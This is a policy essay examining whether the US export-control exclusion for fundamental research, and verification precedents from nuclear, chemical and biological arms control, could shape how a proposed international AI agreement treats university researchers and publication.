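American universities already work under a rule that depends on whether research will be published. The US government requires a licence to export many technologies with both civilian and military uses, and it treats explaining such a technology to a foreign colleague as an export. Few laboratories could operate if this applied to all their work, so the export rules exclude fundamental research, which roughly means research that anyone will be able to read. Drafters who wanted to keep academics out of an AI agreement could copy this exclusion, since universities know how to apply it and the US government has kept it for forty years. Whether it would suit an AI agreement depends on why the export rules include it.

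### What the exclusion covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern these dual-use technologies. Section 734.8 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023) excludes technology and software that come from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. It defines fundamental research as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community", and on which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

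This definition does not mention universities. It covers applied work as well as pure science, and company research can qualify if the employer leaves its researchers free to publish. The exclusion applies to information, not to people, so a professor can have one project that qualifies and another that doesn't.

The fundamental-research exclusion goes back to the Reagan administration. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, addressed the fear that Eastern Bloc governments were collecting American science for their militaries. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by Dale Corson, found that a good deal of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication accounted for only a minor part. The directive called the free exchange of ideas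 vital to American science.

The White House therefore decided that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded research, agencies were to classify it, and to make that decision before awarding the grant. In principle, a scientist would know from the start whether the work was classified.

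The directive covers only federally funded research and allows restrictions that Congress imposes by statute. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued soon afterwards that the directive and its cover memorandum, read carefully, left the administration a loophole. A later president can also replace the directive, though none has.

### The test applied to four cases

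Anyone applying the exclusion has to answer three questions in order:

1. Would the results ordinarily be published?
2. Has the researcher accepted restrictions on publishing them, or on who may take part?
3. Is the thing in question information, or is it a physical object?

The answers matter only if the technology is controlled. US controls now concentrate on advanced AI chips and related technology, so a professor of chip design is more likely to need the exclusion than a professor who studies training methods. But if the government put efficient training methods on its control list, the doctoral student and supervisor with a new optimizer might need the exclusion too.

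If the researchers work under a grant with no conditions on publication, the exclusion covers their optimizer. They can discuss it with anyone in the laboratory and send a draft to a co-author in Beijing. Under 15 CFR 734.7 (*Published*), a manuscript counts as published once researchers submit it to co-authors, editors or reviewers, at home or abroad, intending to make it public if it is accepted. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, research intended for publication qualifies even if no journal accepts it.

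Research loses the exclusion if the company paying for it has a contractual right to block publication. The regulations let a sponsor delay publication only temporarily, to check the draft for proprietary information it supplied or to protect patent rights. Florida International University's *Definitions and Further Information* treats even an open-ended requirement to withhold results "pending review" as a restriction. Under the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions*, a confidentiality agreement between the professor and the sponsor voids the exclusion even if the university's own contract doesn't mention confidentiality. The work qualifies again once the restrictions expire or the company gives them up.

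An unpublished training recipe, meaning a developer's full set of choices about data, settings and the order of training, usually does not qualify for the exclusion, because a frontier company does not intend to publish it. If a professor planned to publish a recipe but then decided to keep it for a start-up, it would become subject to the regulations when she made that decision. A company also cannot exempt its own recipe by lending it to a university. The university's findings may qualify, but the exclusion does not cover controlled technology released to the researchers for their work.

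A thesis on controlled technology can sometimes be sent abroad without a licence. *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, a set of official answers in the 2011 Code of Federal Regulations, covers a graduate who wants to send one to a colleague overseas. He needs no licence if the thesis is catalogued and on the open shelves of the university library. If it is available only somewhere less accessible, he must show that the research behind it was fundamental. A thesis written under the company contract above, and kept out of the library at the sponsor's request, would meet neither condition.

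The last of the three questions rarely matters to theorists, but it would matter to a laboratory that shared equipment. The exclusion covers only data and information, so a group that shipped a server full of H100s to a partner abroad could not rely on it, even if it planned to publish the experiment openly.

### Deemed exports and classroom teaching

BIS's *Export*, the text of section 734.13, defines exports to include any release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and the regulation treats it as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Explaining a controlled technique to a Chinese citizen on a student visa therefore counts as an export to China. If she had later become a permanent resident of Canada, it would count as an export to Canada. The rule exempts US citizens,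 US permanent residents and certain people with protected status under the law. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities among the typical users of deemed export licences.

The concept can apply to AI models as well as laboratory techniques. In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before Anthropic gave any foreign person access to two of its models, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* in The Straits Times. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

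Without the fundamental-research exclusion, a supervisor in a controlled field would have to check the nationality of everyone at a group meeting. The exclusion removes that burden for work intended for publication. A separate education exclusion removes it for science, mathematics and engineering teaching in an institution's catalogue courses and their associated teaching laboratories, even when the subject matter is controlled. A professor can therefore lecture on chip design to foreign students but may need a licence to show one of them an unpublished commercial design.

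The MIRI draft, by contrast, treats teaching as a way of assisting prohibited research. Export controls can exempt catalogue courses because these mostly teach what textbooks already contain. For the MIRI drafters, a course in a prohibited method would increase the number of people who could use it, even if the method was already in a textbook.

### Basic research and the airborne flu paper

Most other advanced economies use a narrower exemption that comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate export controls on conventional arms and dual-use technology. The arrangement's General Technology Note, as reproduced by Global Affairs Canada, exempts technology "in the public domain", "basic scientific research" and the minimum information needed for a patent application. The EU (2025) uses both quoted phrases in its list of dual-use items. An EU summary of the November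 2025 amendments traces the list partly to Wassenaar's December 2024 list and lists no change to the general notes.

The American definition of fundamental research depends on what will happen to the results, while the European definition of basic scientific research depends on the purpose of the work, which must be "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim". *Don't let fear of bioweapons kill off science* (2013), an opinion piece on the Dutch case below, quotes this wording. Work with a practical aim becomes exempt once it is in the public domain, but until then its authors may need a licence to send it abroad, including to a journal.

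Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, ran into this gap when his group wanted to publish how it had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air. In March 2012 the Dutch health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) from CIDRAP, the infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota.

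Fouchier described the study as basic research that also had practical benefits for surveillance, vaccines and antiviral drugs. A Dutch official replied that the exemption for basic research did not apply. CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes Fouchier refusing to seek a permit for a manuscript: "We do not want to create a precedent here." He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). Within weeks he applied under protest, and the government granted the licence in April 2012. His employer went to court over whether he had needed one.

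On 20 September 2013 the District Court of North Holland sided with the government. According to a reposted news report, *Flu researcher Ron Fouchier loses legal fight Over H5N1* (2017), the judges held that making H5N1 airborne had a practical purpose and that the group's choices had led to completely new results, although its methods were known. They accepted that licensing might delay scientific communication but gave more weight to preventing proliferation. They also held that officials should read exceptions strictly and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic research, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*.

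The appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015, on 22 June according to slides on the website of UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office, or on 15 July according to Arms Control Law. The judges held that the lower court should not have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received one. They did not find that his work was basic research, and the original question still has no binding answer. Charatsis, in *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*, concludes that the exemption's scope is contested in the United States as well as in Europe.

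The district court's reasoning is still a useful warning for AI, since machine-learning research nearly always has a practical aim. FlashAttention was meant to make models run faster, and DPO was meant to make training them on human preferences cheaper. Both combined known techniques to get new results. On the Dutch judges' reading, neither would be basic research. A study that finds a scaling law (a formula predicting how a model's error falls as its size, data and computation grow) has a better claim, because it describes a regularity in nature or something like one. But companies use such formulas to plan their training runs, and an official could reasonably call that a practical purpose.

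Which researchers the treaty covers would therefore depend mostly on which of the two definitions it used. All 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue come from published papers. If the researchers were free to publish from the start, the American definition would exempt every method, including the transformer, while a strict purpose test might exempt none.

### Pressure on the exclusion in the United States

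The American exclusion is under pressure in the United States, though officials have mostly worked around it. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (March 2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes how a presidential memorandum of January 2021 led agencies to collect more information from universities and to require research security programmes. The National Science Foundation has since restricted awards to people and institutions linked to foreign talent-recruitment programmes that the government considers malign, and the Education Department has opened a new portal where universities report foreign money. Mayer Brown concludes that export controls, grant management and research security, which universities once handled separately, are merging.

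Congress has gone further with Pentagon money. Since fiscal year 2025 it has barred the Defense Department from funding fundamental research done in collaboration with academic institutions on a blacklist known as the Section 1286 list, or with anyone they employ. Mondaq's *The Pentagon Gives 30 Universities Two Weeks To Audit And Report* (2026) counts 130 foreign institutions on the list, most of them in China and the rest in Russia and Iran, and says a July 2026 expansion added prominent civilian universities. A senior Pentagon official can waive the bar case by case. Two bills introduced in September 2025 would apply a similar rule to all federal funding and to a wider group of Chinese universities.

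On 17 August 2026 the Pentagon gave 30 American institutions two weeks to audit their foreign ties. The institutions also had to assess whether they had exposed export-controlled information, or risk losing eligibility for federal research funding, as Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026) reported. The American Council on Education objected that the announcement implied wrongdoing without evidence. In October the Pentagon reported more than 80 "termination-related actions" across the 30 universities, in a release that the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions* (2026) reproduces. Some of these actions were precautionary and ended relationships with organisations that were not on the list. *Moolenaar* (2026), a statement from the House Select Committee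 on the Chinese Communist Party, credited the audits with protecting American technological dominance.

These measures do not change the definition of fundamental research in section 734.8. BIS has been rewriting the rules on AI hardware. Its interim rule of November 2026 rescinded a January 2025 control on the weights of advanced AI models, which the government had already said it would not enforce. None of the main changes listed in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) affects the fundamental-research exclusion. Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research*, its guidance for staff, still presents the exclusion as available, depending on the sponsor's conditions and the nature of the work.

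The assumption behind the exclusion has changed. A professor with a Pentagon grant is not allowed to write a paper with an employee of a listed Chinese university, even if the whole paper will be public. Congress is evidently worried about what collaborators learn from each other as they work, such as how to run an experiment or which approaches failed. That concern is about people and relationships, so it is closer to the reasons for a personnel list than to the reasoning behind the exclusion in 1985.

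### Copying the exclusion into an AI agreement

The argument for carrying the exclusion over to AI has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Like export controls, an AI agreement exists to keep a dangerous technology from the wrong people.
2. Once a method is public, everyone has it, so restricting it achieves nothing.
3. Open research brings large benefits that restrictions would damage.
4. Universities add little to the danger compared with companies and governments.
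5. An AI agreement should therefore leave out research whose authors intend to publish it.

The analogy with export controls holds for some agreements and fails for others. Reddie (2026) explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls regulate movement across borders. He finds them a poor fit even for today's AI models, which can stay on servers in the United States while customers everywhere use them. Export controls also depend on distinguishing people who may have a technology from people who may not. An AI agreement might have a similar aim if its members mainly feared that one of them would gain a secret lead. Publication would then reassure them, because a method that everyone can read gives nobody an advantage.

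The MIRI draft aims instead to keep certain methods from existing, or at least from spreading, whoever holds them. Suppose the student's optimizer saved 90 percent of the computation instead of 10. A job that would have kept an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s busy for two years would now take about ten weeks. If she published the method, every group with 16 H100s would have this ability, including any secret project, rather than just one group. Export control law exempts published research, but under such a treaty publishing would be the most harmful thing she could do.

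The premise that restricting public information achieves nothing holds only for work that is already published. Section 734.8 also protects work that researchers intend to publish but haven't yet, and a government could still stop that work from appearing. The Dutch government claimed this power over Fouchier's manuscript. In 1985 the White House chose not to use it for unclassified research, because it judged that the harm secrecy would do to American science outweighed what openness would give away. The exclusion therefore rests on weighing harms against benefits, and anyone designing an AI agreement would have to weigh them again.

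The balance between the risk of leaks and the benefits of open research could be different for AI. The Corson study found that universities were a minor source of leaks to the Soviet Union. In Barnett's catalogue, about a fifth of the methods come from academia. These findings measure different things, but if the agreement restricts methods, a fifth is hard to dismiss as minor. The benefits of open research may also be larger for AI, since people use machine learning in medicine, climate science and most other fields.

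US export regulations normally do not cover material posted online without restrictions, but section 734.7 makes exceptions. Some encryption software remains subject to the regulations after publication, as do files posted online that are ready to load into a machine and make a gun or its frame. Officials evidently concluded that posting the gun files was itself the problem, because anyone with a suitable machine could then produce a weapon. These exceptions are narrow and concern files that a machine can use more or less directly, whereas most machine-learning papers need skilled people to apply them. Still, they show that drafters can keep a general exclusion for open research and remove particular items from it.

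Copying the exclusion literally would also reward the wrong decision. Section 734.8 keeps published results outside the regulations, but a result comes under them if the researcher decides to hold it back. Under the same rule in an AI agreement, a group that found a tenfold saving would lose its exemption if it kept the method quiet out of caution instead of posting it online.

| Case | US exclusion | Consequence under a treaty that limits methods |
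|---|---|---|
| Optimizer from an unrestricted grant | Applies | Inspectors can read about the method, and so can a secret project |
| Same optimizer, with a sponsor who can block publication | Fails until the sponsor gives up that right | The method spreads less, but inspectors may not hear of it |
| Company's unpublished training recipe | Fails | The recipe stays inside the company, where inspectors need access to find it |
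| Thesis on open library shelves | Applies | The method is public, though few people may notice |

The table also contains the best reply to this objection. A treaty body cannot respond to a method it has never heard of. If researchers publish, inspectors can read the paper, the technical body can lower its computation limits to match, and other governments can judge how advanced a rival's universities are. A rule that punished publication might drive the same research into private channels, where a cautious government would assume the worst. This argument is serious, and it may be decisive for modest improvements like the 10 percent optimizer, because any single paper does little harm and publication lets the treaty body keep track of the field.

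The reply is less convincing when the advance is large. Inspectors would learn of a method that cuts computation by 90 percent on the same day as everyone else, and no one could recall it. Lowering the computation limits in response would constrain developers who obey the law, while a secret project would keep the benefit. Openness makes such methods easier to detect but does not prevent their spread, so the reply works best for an agreement that can tolerate a method as long as everyone knows about it.

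Drafters could instead borrow the other half of NSDD-189, under which officials decide before a project begins whether it is secret and leave all other research unrestricted. In an AI agreement, the technical body would list a few forbidden topics, and researchers working on anything else could publish without permission. Scientists would find this far more predictable than a purpose test, under which they might not learn that their work was not basic until a court ruled on it. But while agencies can attach conditions to grants, these wouldn't reach a volunteer who has a few chips and no grant. Officials would also have to judge a project's effects in advance, which is the same difficulty that arises in screening research plans.

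Any treaty that required review before publication would also interfere with the American exclusion. A professor waiting for a treaty body's clearance would not be free to publish, so her work would probably lose its excluded status in the meantime. If the subject was on the control list, she might then need a licence to discuss it with her own foreign students. Section 734.8 allows for researchers who voluntarily submit their work to the US government for review and release it on the agreed terms, but it has no equivalent provision for review by an international body. The Commerce Department could add one, but the treaty's drafters would need to ask for it.

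### Exempting the work and exempting the person

Even if an agreement exempted open research completely, negotiators would still have to decide whether states must list the people who do it. The American exclusion offers no guidance on this because it applies to technology and software, not people. The Apertus engineers, for example, built an open model, and work of that kind could easily qualify as fundamental research, but publishing a paper does not make their skills public. Someone who has kept a training run going on thousands of chips knows much that is never published.

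The rationale for the exclusion applies to some of the duties a list might impose more than to others. The White House wanted ideas to circulate freely, which is a strong reason to exempt open research from advance registration and review before publication. A register of names or a duty to report a new job does not slow that circulation. Either may still discourage people from entering a field or expose them to government pressure, but those objections concern the effects on people rather than the circulation of ideas.

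Some members of Congress have already tried to separate the two. Mayer Brown describes an amendment drafted for the fiscal year 2026 defence authorisation act but not enacted. It would have applied to universities doing Pentagon-funded research related to items under dual-use export controls. Each university would have had to identify and assess its "covered researchers", track what they did after leaving, and report to the Commerce Department if they went on to work with designated foreign entities. The researchers themselves would have had to keep reporting for a set period.

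The amendment comes close to a personnel list in domestic law, although the names would have stayed with American authorities and the aim was to catch transfers to rivals. It covered employees on the research team as well as the professor in charge, and whether it applied depended on the subject and funding of the research, regardless of any plans to publish. A university could therefore have kept track of a former research assistant even if the professor's papers remained outside export controls.

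## How nuclear, chemical and biological controls treated university scientists

The main agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons cover subjects that universities study. Under them, states declare materials, buildings or research projects, but none requires states to keep a standing list of scientists. Governments did identify individual scientists in three other settings: Iraq in 2002, the programmes that found civilian work for former Soviet weapons scientists, and the US rules on dangerous pathogens.

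### Nuclear research under the Additional Protocol

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally concentrated on nuclear material. States accounted for their uranium and plutonium, and inspectors checked the accounts. This left a gap, because engineers can develop a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, to an advanced stage without putting any uranium in it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme, and the agency's members agreed on stronger rules. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), usually called the Additional Protocol, is a standard text that states can adopt on top of their existing agreements.

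A state that adopts the International Atomic Energy Agency's Additional Protocol must describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle even when the research involves no nuclear material. The protocol names seven areas, including enrichment, reactors, fuel fabrication and the reprocessing of spent fuel. The state must declare work in all seven if the government funds, authorises or controls it. Otherwise, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report work on enrichment, reprocessing and certain kinds of waste. A professor developing fuel pellets with a ministry grant is therefore covered, while a private company doing the same work without state involvement is not.

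Article 18 excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research". It also excludes several applied subjects, such as medical and agricultural uses, health effects and improved maintenance. States found the first exclusion hard to apply, so the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), which are advisory, reduce it to two questions:

1. Would the research, if it succeeded, have a direct application?
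2. Does that application relate to one of the seven areas?

If both answers are yes, the state should report the work. The protocol covers a chemist who measures reaction rates for a new reprocessing method, but not one who does similar work to recover a medical isotope. It also covers computer simulations, so a group without a laboratory can fall under it.

Drafters of an AI agreement could keep the two questions and replace the seven areas with the steps in building a frontier model. The doctoral student's optimizer would then be reportable regardless of how much it saves, because it applies directly to training. Most of the 36 methods in Barnett's catalogue would also be reportable. A mathematical study of why neural networks learn at all might be exempt. Unlike the American exclusion for fundamental research, this test does not depend on whether the researchers will publish.

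This test is broad, but under the protocol, meeting it leads only to a short entry on a form, not a ban. The IAEA guidelines give sample entries for an imaginary country, Ruritania. One covers a computer program, written at the University of Ruritania, that calculates how nuclear fuel burns up in a reactor. The entry gives the department, street address, project number, sponsors, purpose and completion date, but not the name of anyone doing the work. The state updates its entries by 15 May each year, and the researchers don't need the agency's permission to begin.

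In another sample entry, a government laboratory in Ruritania is studying whether a laser method for separating stable isotopes could also enrich uranium. The sample has no entry for the original work at the university that invented the method. The research becomes reportable when someone tries to adapt it to uranium. Nuclear engineers may need years for that kind of step, which gives an inspector time to notice. The same rule would work less well for AI, because a developer can often adopt a published optimizer by changing a few lines of code. If an AI agreement required reporting only when someone applied a method to a frontier model, inspectors would usually learn of it too late.

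The agency has limited powers to follow up on declarations. Its inspectors may not check them "mechanistically or systematically". They can visit a declared research location to resolve a question or an inconsistency, normally with at least 24 hours' notice and after giving the state a chance to explain. There, they may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine production and shipping records. The protocol's list of permitted activities does not include interviews.

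The protocol comes closest to naming people in Article 2.b.(ii). If the agency thinks that activity outside a nuclear site may be connected with it, the agency can ask the state for the identity of the "person or entity" responsible. The name of a university would presumably be enough. None of this would help inspectors notice that a scientist had disappeared. If a centrifuge specialist left a declared university project for a secret one, the declared project's next annual entry could be identical to the last.

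### A limit in grams for chemical laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts dangerous chemicals into schedules. Schedule 1 contains those with the fewest peaceful uses, including the nerve agents sarin and VX. Universities may still make them for research, and what the state must report depends on the amount. The limits are in Part VI of the convention's verification annex, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

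| Production of Schedule 1 chemicals | Limit | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, for research, medicine or pharmaceuticals | Under 100 g a year per facility | None |
| Other facility, for the same purposes | Up to 10 kg a year per facility | Yes, with state approval |
| One facility for protective purposes | Up to 10 kg a year | Yes, with state approval |
| Single small-scale facility | Within the state's total | Yes, with state approval |
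| Everything a state holds for permitted purposes | 1 tonne at any time | Prohibited above this |

The first row is the exemption that covers university laboratories, although it doesn't mention universities. It applies to any laboratory that stays under 100 grams, whoever works there and whether or not they publish. It does not apply to protective work, such as testing equipment meant to shield soldiers from nerve agents, even if the amounts are tiny. The transfer rules also still apply to a professor who sends a sample to a colleague in another member state. Both governments must normally notify the treaty's secretariat at least 30 days beforehand, and the recipient may not pass the sample on to a third country.

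Larger facilities report the chemicals they make, the quantities, the methods and the equipment, but not who works there. Individual chemists are involved only during inspections, when the convention gives inspectors the right to interview facility personnel. Scher cites this right in support of interviewing AI researchers. A laboratory that makes under 100 grams receives no routine inspections, so its students would ordinarily never meet an inspector. A member state can demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, but Scher notes that none has ever done so.

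The MIRI draft's tiers for training runs have a similar structure. A limit on quantity is a reasonable way to exempt small chemistry laboratories because the danger increases with the quantity, and it would take more than 11,000 laboratories making 90 grams of sarin each to reach a tonne. A limit on computation works in the same way for the models that a university trains, but not for the methods it invents. If a student devises a better training method on eight chips, a company with 100,000 chips can use it the next day.

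### Staff numbers and publications in the biological forms

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Since 1987 its members have instead exchanged annual reports, called confidence-building measures, which are due by 15 April. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) describes participation as a requirement for all member states. The same office's *Revised forms for the submission of the Confidence-Building Measures* (2012) distinguishes ordinary high-containment laboratories from biological defence programmes.

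| Part of the forms | What it covers | What the state reports about people |
|---|---|---|
| A, part 1 | Maximum-containment laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens | Nothing about staff |
| A, part 2 (ii) | Each national biological defence programme as a whole | Nothing about individuals; the share of funds spent in universities, companies and other outside facilities |
| A, part 2 (iii) | Facilities that devote a substantial part of their resources to such a programme | Number of staff, divided into military and civilian and by type of job; scientific disciplines; authors of recent papers |
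| C | Publication of research | Nothing about staff; states may describe their publication policies |
| F | Past offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | No list of participants |

A university with a maximum-containment laboratory would report the laboratory's location, funding and size, and the microbes studied there. It would report staff numbers only if the laboratory did enough work for a biological defence programme, which a small minority do. The requirement to report staff numbers depends on the facility's purpose, regardless of its virologists' expertise.

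Names appear in only one place in these five parts. A declared defence facility must list its publicly available papers from the past twelve months, with their authors. This gives a partial list of the scientists who work there, but it omits anyone whose work is secret, and those are the people a government worried about a hidden programme would want to identify. The headcounts are more useful. If a facility reported 60 scientists one year and 25 the next, other governments could ask where 35 people had gone without knowing who any of them were.

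An AI agreement could borrow this idea by having university groups that run large training experiments report each year how many of their people have the relevant skills. That would protect privacy better than a list of names but would be easier to falsify. A state could replace a departing expert with a new graduate and report no change. Only a list of names, or an interview with a former colleague, would reveal the substitution.

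The biological forms also encourage the openness that an AI agreement might restrict. Measure C recommends that basic research in the biosciences generally be unclassified, and applied research as far as possible. Member states also agreed to promote exchanges between scientists, to reduce suspicion by letting foreign visitors see what their colleagues are doing. Like open publication, such contact would reassure AI powers that fear each other's secret programmes, but not those that also fear what the collaborators might discover together.

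### Iraq's list of names

The closest precedent for a personnel list is Iraq. In November 2002 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to cooperate with weapons inspectors. The IAEA inspected for nuclear weapons, and a commission called UNMOVIC inspected for chemical and biological weapons and missiles. The resolution entitled both to the names of everyone who worked, or had worked, in Iraq's weapons programmes or in the related research, development and production facilities. This wording covered the staff of a university laboratory that had worked for a programme, but not a physicist elsewhere in the same university who had no connection to weapons.

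Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, asked for the names on 12 December. He suggested that Iraq work downwards "in pyramid fashion", from the leaders to managers, scientists, engineers and technicians, leaving out the lowest layer, according to a text of his remarks published by the Acronym Institute. Dawn's *Iraq drafting requested list of scientists* quotes a UN spokesman who put the limit slightly differently, at "scientists and engineers". Even for a few programmes in one country, the inspectors had to decide how junior a person could be and still matter. According to an IAEA statement (2002), the list arrived on 28 December with over 500 names.

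According to RFE/RL, Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had initially named about 400 experts in chemical and biological weapons, while reports from the previous UN mission linked more than 3,500 people to those programmes. He evidently thought the gap was too large, though the larger figure could include people from the layers he had allowed Iraq to omit. He suggested that an accurate list would help settle questions about the old programme, as UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reported.

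Inspectors could criticise the list only because their predecessors had spent the 1990s collecting names. An AI treaty body would start without such records. It could check academics against the published literature, but company researchers, who matter more, publish less, so omissions among them would be harder to find.

The short list was poor evidence of hidden weapons. After the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, their investigators found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. An incomplete list can result from bad records, fear, obstruction or honest disagreement about who counts, as well as from a secret programme. A missing name would be a reasonable cause for concern on an AI list limited to a few hundred engineers who have run very large training jobs. But if the list had to include every student who has contributed to a frontier-relevant method, every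 state would miss people, and a suspicious rival could treat any omission as concealment.

Inspectors also visited universities. In December 2002 an IAEA team examined Baghdad Technical University and asked to speak to one of its scientists, who agreed to a long private interview about technical activities in Iraq. UN News' *UN resumes interviews of scientists on Iraqi arms programme* (2002) describes it as the first such interview in four years. The inspectors reached him before Iraq had delivered its list. Inspectors later found some 3,000 pages of documents when they searched another scientist's home, after the government had claimed it had no more papers to hand over. They learned things from visits and searches that they could not have learned from a list, although a good list might have helped them decide sooner where to go.

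According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA's work programme also included identifying any personnel whom Iraq could use to rebuild a nuclear weapons programme in the future. This criterion selects people for what they know, which is close to the reason for listing frontier AI researchers. But the Security Council imposed these duties on a country that had lost one war and faced another. States negotiating the Additional Protocol as equals agreed to declare projects and addresses, and states negotiating an AI agreement would be in a similar position.

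### Deciding who was a weapons scientist

When the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. In the early 1990s the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow to pay these scientists for civilian research. The centre had to decide who counted as a former weapons scientist, but it had no physical material to measure, and secretive institutes held the best records. Outsiders therefore relied heavily on what the scientists and their employers told them.

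The US Department of Energy ran a related programme, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. In a 2007 report, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 97 of its projects, involving about 6,450 scientists. More than half of the scientists had never claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Officials at institutes in Russia and Ukraine told the auditors that the money helped them recruit and keep younger scientists, which was nearly the opposite of the programme's purpose.

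Money probably explains much of the difference from Iraq. A Russian institute gained funding by putting more people on its projects, so the numbers grew. Iraq gained nothing by naming people and exposed them to questioning, so its list was short. A state that joined an AI agreement would be closer to Iraq's position if listed researchers faced interviews and travel checks. If listed laboratories received something valuable, such as access to computing facilities, universities might instead list people with little relevant skill. In both cases the treaty body would need its own way to judge expertise. For AI researchers, it could examine papers, code and records of large training runs, which is more evidence than the auditors had for most Soviet scientists.

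### Clearance for work with dangerous pathogens

Under the American rules on select agents, the government clears university scientists one by one. Select agents are pathogens and toxins on a federal list, such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. Congress strengthened the rules after someone mailed letters containing anthrax in 2001, killing five people. A laboratory that holds these agents must register, and everyone with access to them, including doctoral students as well as professors, needs government approval after an FBI background check. The law bars certain people from access, including those with serious criminal convictions and most citizens of countries that the United States designates as sponsors of terrorism.

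The rules require individual approval only for people with access to a controlled material. A biologist who studies the anthrax genome on a computer needs no approval, however much she knows, but her student needs it to work with the live bacterium. He no longer needs it once he moves to another project and gives up his access. The university knows whom to put forward for approval because it controls access to the laboratory.

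In a 2010 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, M. Beatrice Dias and colleagues compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, counting papers, authors and collaborations between institutions. For comparison they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that was not on the select agent list. If the rules were driving scientists away, research on anthrax and Ebola should have fared worse than research on *Klebsiella*.

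After 2002, more researchers published more papers on both agents, and more institutions worked together. But authors entered and left the field faster than in the comparison field, and each paper took roughly two to five times as much US funding as before.

Background checks should not be blamed for all of these changes. Federal spending on biological defence rose sharply after the 2001 attacks, and new laboratories cost a lot before they produce any papers. The rules also required secure rooms, inventories and inspections, and the study could not separate their effects from those of background checks. A register of AI researchers would not require secure storage for pathogens, so it should cost less. The faster turnover of authors is more relevant, because it could mean that some scientists tried the field and found the rules too burdensome. However, the new money may also have attracted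 people who never intended to stay.

### Why the material triggers worked

Arranged by what brings a scientist under the rules, most of these systems attach to a thing or a place.

| System | What triggers coverage | Does anyone supply names? |
|---|---|---|
| Additional Protocol | Research projects in seven areas of the fuel cycle | Only on request, and "person or entity" |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Quantity of a listed chemical at a facility | No |
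| Biological confidence-building forms | High-containment laboratories and defence facilities | Only as authors of papers |
| US select agent rules | Access to a listed pathogen or toxin | Yes, for everyone with access |
| Iraq under Resolution 1441 | Past or present association with a weapons programme | Yes |
| Moscow science centre and the related US programme | Weapons expertise | Yes, largely by self-description |

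The Additional Protocol is a partial exception because it covers research that doesn't involve nuclear material, but the state still reports an activity at an address. Only the last two systems depended on what a person knew or had done, and in both, outsiders disputed whether the right people were included.

Governments could leave most university scientists alone because knowledge was not enough to make a weapon. Thousands of physicists understand how a nuclear bomb works, but they can't build one without enriched uranium or plutonium, which take large plants to produce. Inspectors can measure these materials, and traces on a wall or in the soil can reveal an undeclared plant. The treaties could therefore allow a great deal of open research and still control the production of weapons material.

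AI chips are the nearest equivalent to the materials that nuclear and chemical treaties control, because frontier training needs so many of them. On this view, an AI agreement should follow those treaties and control chips, exempt small laboratories and leave professors off the personnel list. If a university publishes an efficient training method but nobody outside monitored facilities has enough chips to use it, the harm is limited.

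This argument is strong for rules about training large models but weaker for rules about research. Scher observes that chips and data centres are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that research needs relatively few chips. He regards a cluster of eight H100s as effectively undetectable, since he knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world. Code and training methods leave no physical traces for inspectors to test. The chips also have ordinary uses, so finding eight of them in a biology department would not prove a violation.

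The older treaties never had to deal with university research that steadily weakened their thresholds. Better design reduces the plutonium in a bomb only so far, and a chemist's paper does not make 100 grams of sarin more potent. Better training methods, however, let AI developers do more with the same number of chips. Scher and colleagues therefore rely on chip tracking to enforce their training limits and on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce their research limits.

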